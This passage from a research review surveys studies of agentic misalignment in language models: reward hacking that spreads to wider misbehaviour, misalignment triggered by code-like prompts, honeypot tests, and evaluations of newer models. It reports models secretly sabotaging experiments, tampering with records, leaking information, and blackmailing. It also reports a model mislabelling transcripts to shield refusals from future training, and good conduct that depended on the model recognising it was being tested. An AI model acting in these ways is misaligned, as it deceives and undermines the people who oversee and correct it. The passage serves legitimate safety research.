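Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether chat training would carry over better if it looked a little more like agentic work. They started with reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to trick the model into complying. Most of these tasks had a short system prompt or none. They added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of the tasks without changing the user's messages. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person always took part in the conversation.

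With these tasks in the mixture, the model improved faster on the honeypots. *Teaching Claude Why* says in its introduction that this training reduced agentic misalignment substantially, but its results section describes the gain as small, though significant. The researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together. Some of the new system prompts described situations in which the harmful request might seem acceptable, which could have made the task harder and more instructive. Training with each change separately would show how much the tool descriptions contribute.

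### Does training have to cover every setting?

The researchers argue that Claude 4 misbehaved with tools because its safety training had almost no examples with tools. But training on the advice data, in which the model also used no tools, nearly eliminated the misbehaviour on these tests. The older chat data must therefore have lacked something else, perhaps explanations of why one action is better than another. Conversely, training on the first honeypot dataset did little to reduce the misbehaviour, even though that dataset closely matched the tests.

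In these experiments, training in the right setting was neither necessary nor enough. It helps developers that such training wasn't necessary, because they can't write an example for every situation in which an agent might do harm. But coverage is also harder to judge, because knowing which settings are in the training data isn't enough to predict which behaviour will carry over.

Variety still helped, much as mixed prompt formats helped models with unfamiliar tasks. The unneeded tools sped up learning, and the researchers report that the gains from advice, documents and varied tasks added up. But they measured success mainly on three kinds of honeypot, so other agentic situations may need their own examples.

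### Misbehaviour that depends on the context

Chat training can also make a problem less visible without removing it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the task as intended) on Anthropic's own coding tasks. The models then began to misbehave in unrelated tests, an effect known as emergent misalignment. After RLHF on chat-like prompts, they behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in agentic ones, though more varied RLHF helped.

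MacDiarmid and colleagues' models picked up the bad behaviour during reinforcement learning, whereas Claude 4 seems to have inherited it from pre-training, as Kutasov and colleagues propose. In both cases, ordinary chat training failed to correct what the models did with tools.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar pattern without any tools. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant writes insecure code without saying so. Training on this data alone makes the model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When they mixed in ordinary helpful chat, so that insecure code made up 20% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard questions were misaligned. The rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a string of Python code, a format that resembles the training data.

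In another experiment, the researchers trained the model first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful chat examples. This is closer to a developer discovering a problem and trying to correct it. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on standard questions and fell to 0.41% with the code-like prompt, which is low but still about ten times the standard rate. The experiment used SFT, so it doesn't show how much misalignment would remain after RLHF.

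*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on well-behaved responses could make it behave worse on closely related questions. Llama-3.2-3B gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of privacy questions after training on good privacy examples, compared with 13% after training on good safety examples. The damage was mostly confined to the topic of the training data, so a general test could easily miss it.

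### Attempts to reproduce the spread

Outside researchers can't repeat MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment exactly, because Anthropic hasn't released Claude's weights or its training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, built an open version with two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, which they describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one setting, the prompt described possible hacks but told the model not to use them. In the other, the models had learned about the hacks from invented documents.

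All four models learned to hack in the first setting, but only the Olmo models did in the second. Wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. These are the results for the Olmo models in the second setting, each trained twice.

| Model | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
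| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The highest average, from the first run, depends almost entirely on the colleague test. Without it, the average over the other five tests would be about 2.4%. As a control, the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled. The 7B model still became slightly more misaligned, so hacking may not explain all of its score. The increase over the control was clearer for Olmo 32B. The documents alone had also made Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS model more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues hadn't seen in their own experiments.

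A later experiment with GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 found essentially no spread to the behaviour measured by MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests, though the models did hack more often in some new tasks. They had learned from a wider range of coding tasks, without documents or hints about hacks. Neither model was immune to broad misalignment, since ordinary SFT on insecure code could still cause it in both. The wider range of hacks may have taught them separate tricks instead of a general habit of cheating, or the missing documents may explain the difference from the earlier result.

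Reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour but often doesn't, and nobody yet knows which conditions determine whether it does. Both attempts examined only this link. They didn't test whether later chat-based RLHF would hide the problem in chat and leave it in agentic work, so that part of MacDiarmid and colleagues' result still needs an outside replication.

### New failures in newer models

The original blackmail test has become less informative because later models may have been trained on descriptions of it. That wasn't possible for the models in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, which had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage on four newer models, 48 times in total, and concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

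Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in models from six companies. They had an AI auditor simulate fictional workplaces and then read the transcripts. In one scenario, an agent objects to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. The agent can secretly sabotage the experiment or openly interfere without permission. In another, a startup founder has an agent tidy up records that show a suspicious payment to himself. In a third, an agent at an AI company learns that the company is publishing a misleading safety result, and might leak confidential information. The table shows the number of failures in 20 runs.

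| Model | Secret sabotage | Open interference | Tampering with records | Leaking information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

These figures can't be used to rank the models. With only 20 runs, a model that never failed could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%. The researchers also adjusted each scenario until particular models failed, so a low score may mean only that nobody looked for a version that would make that model fail. The count of leaks also leaves out subtler behaviour. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't email outsiders, so it gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her write a post that raised the issue with researchers at other companies.

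Claude models did worst in a scenario without tools. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused on ethical grounds to follow an order, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When the prompt instead said that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used to discourage the behaviour they showed, it was wrong 3.3% of the time. The transcripts were the same, so the stated consequence must have changed the answers.

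Stricter labelling instructions greatly reduced these errors. Letting models decline also helped, though Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of attempts. Other companies' models made far fewer errors, but the transcripts concerned values that Claude models seem especially inclined to defend.

Training Claude to reason from principles could conceivably contribute to such failures, because in them the model acts on its ethical judgement when its task is only to report what happened. Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Lynch and colleagues tested this. One could test it by giving the labelling task to two copies of the same model, only one of them trained on the advice data.

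Lynch and colleagues also report that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. That is far below Opus 4's 96%, but it means some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising the test.
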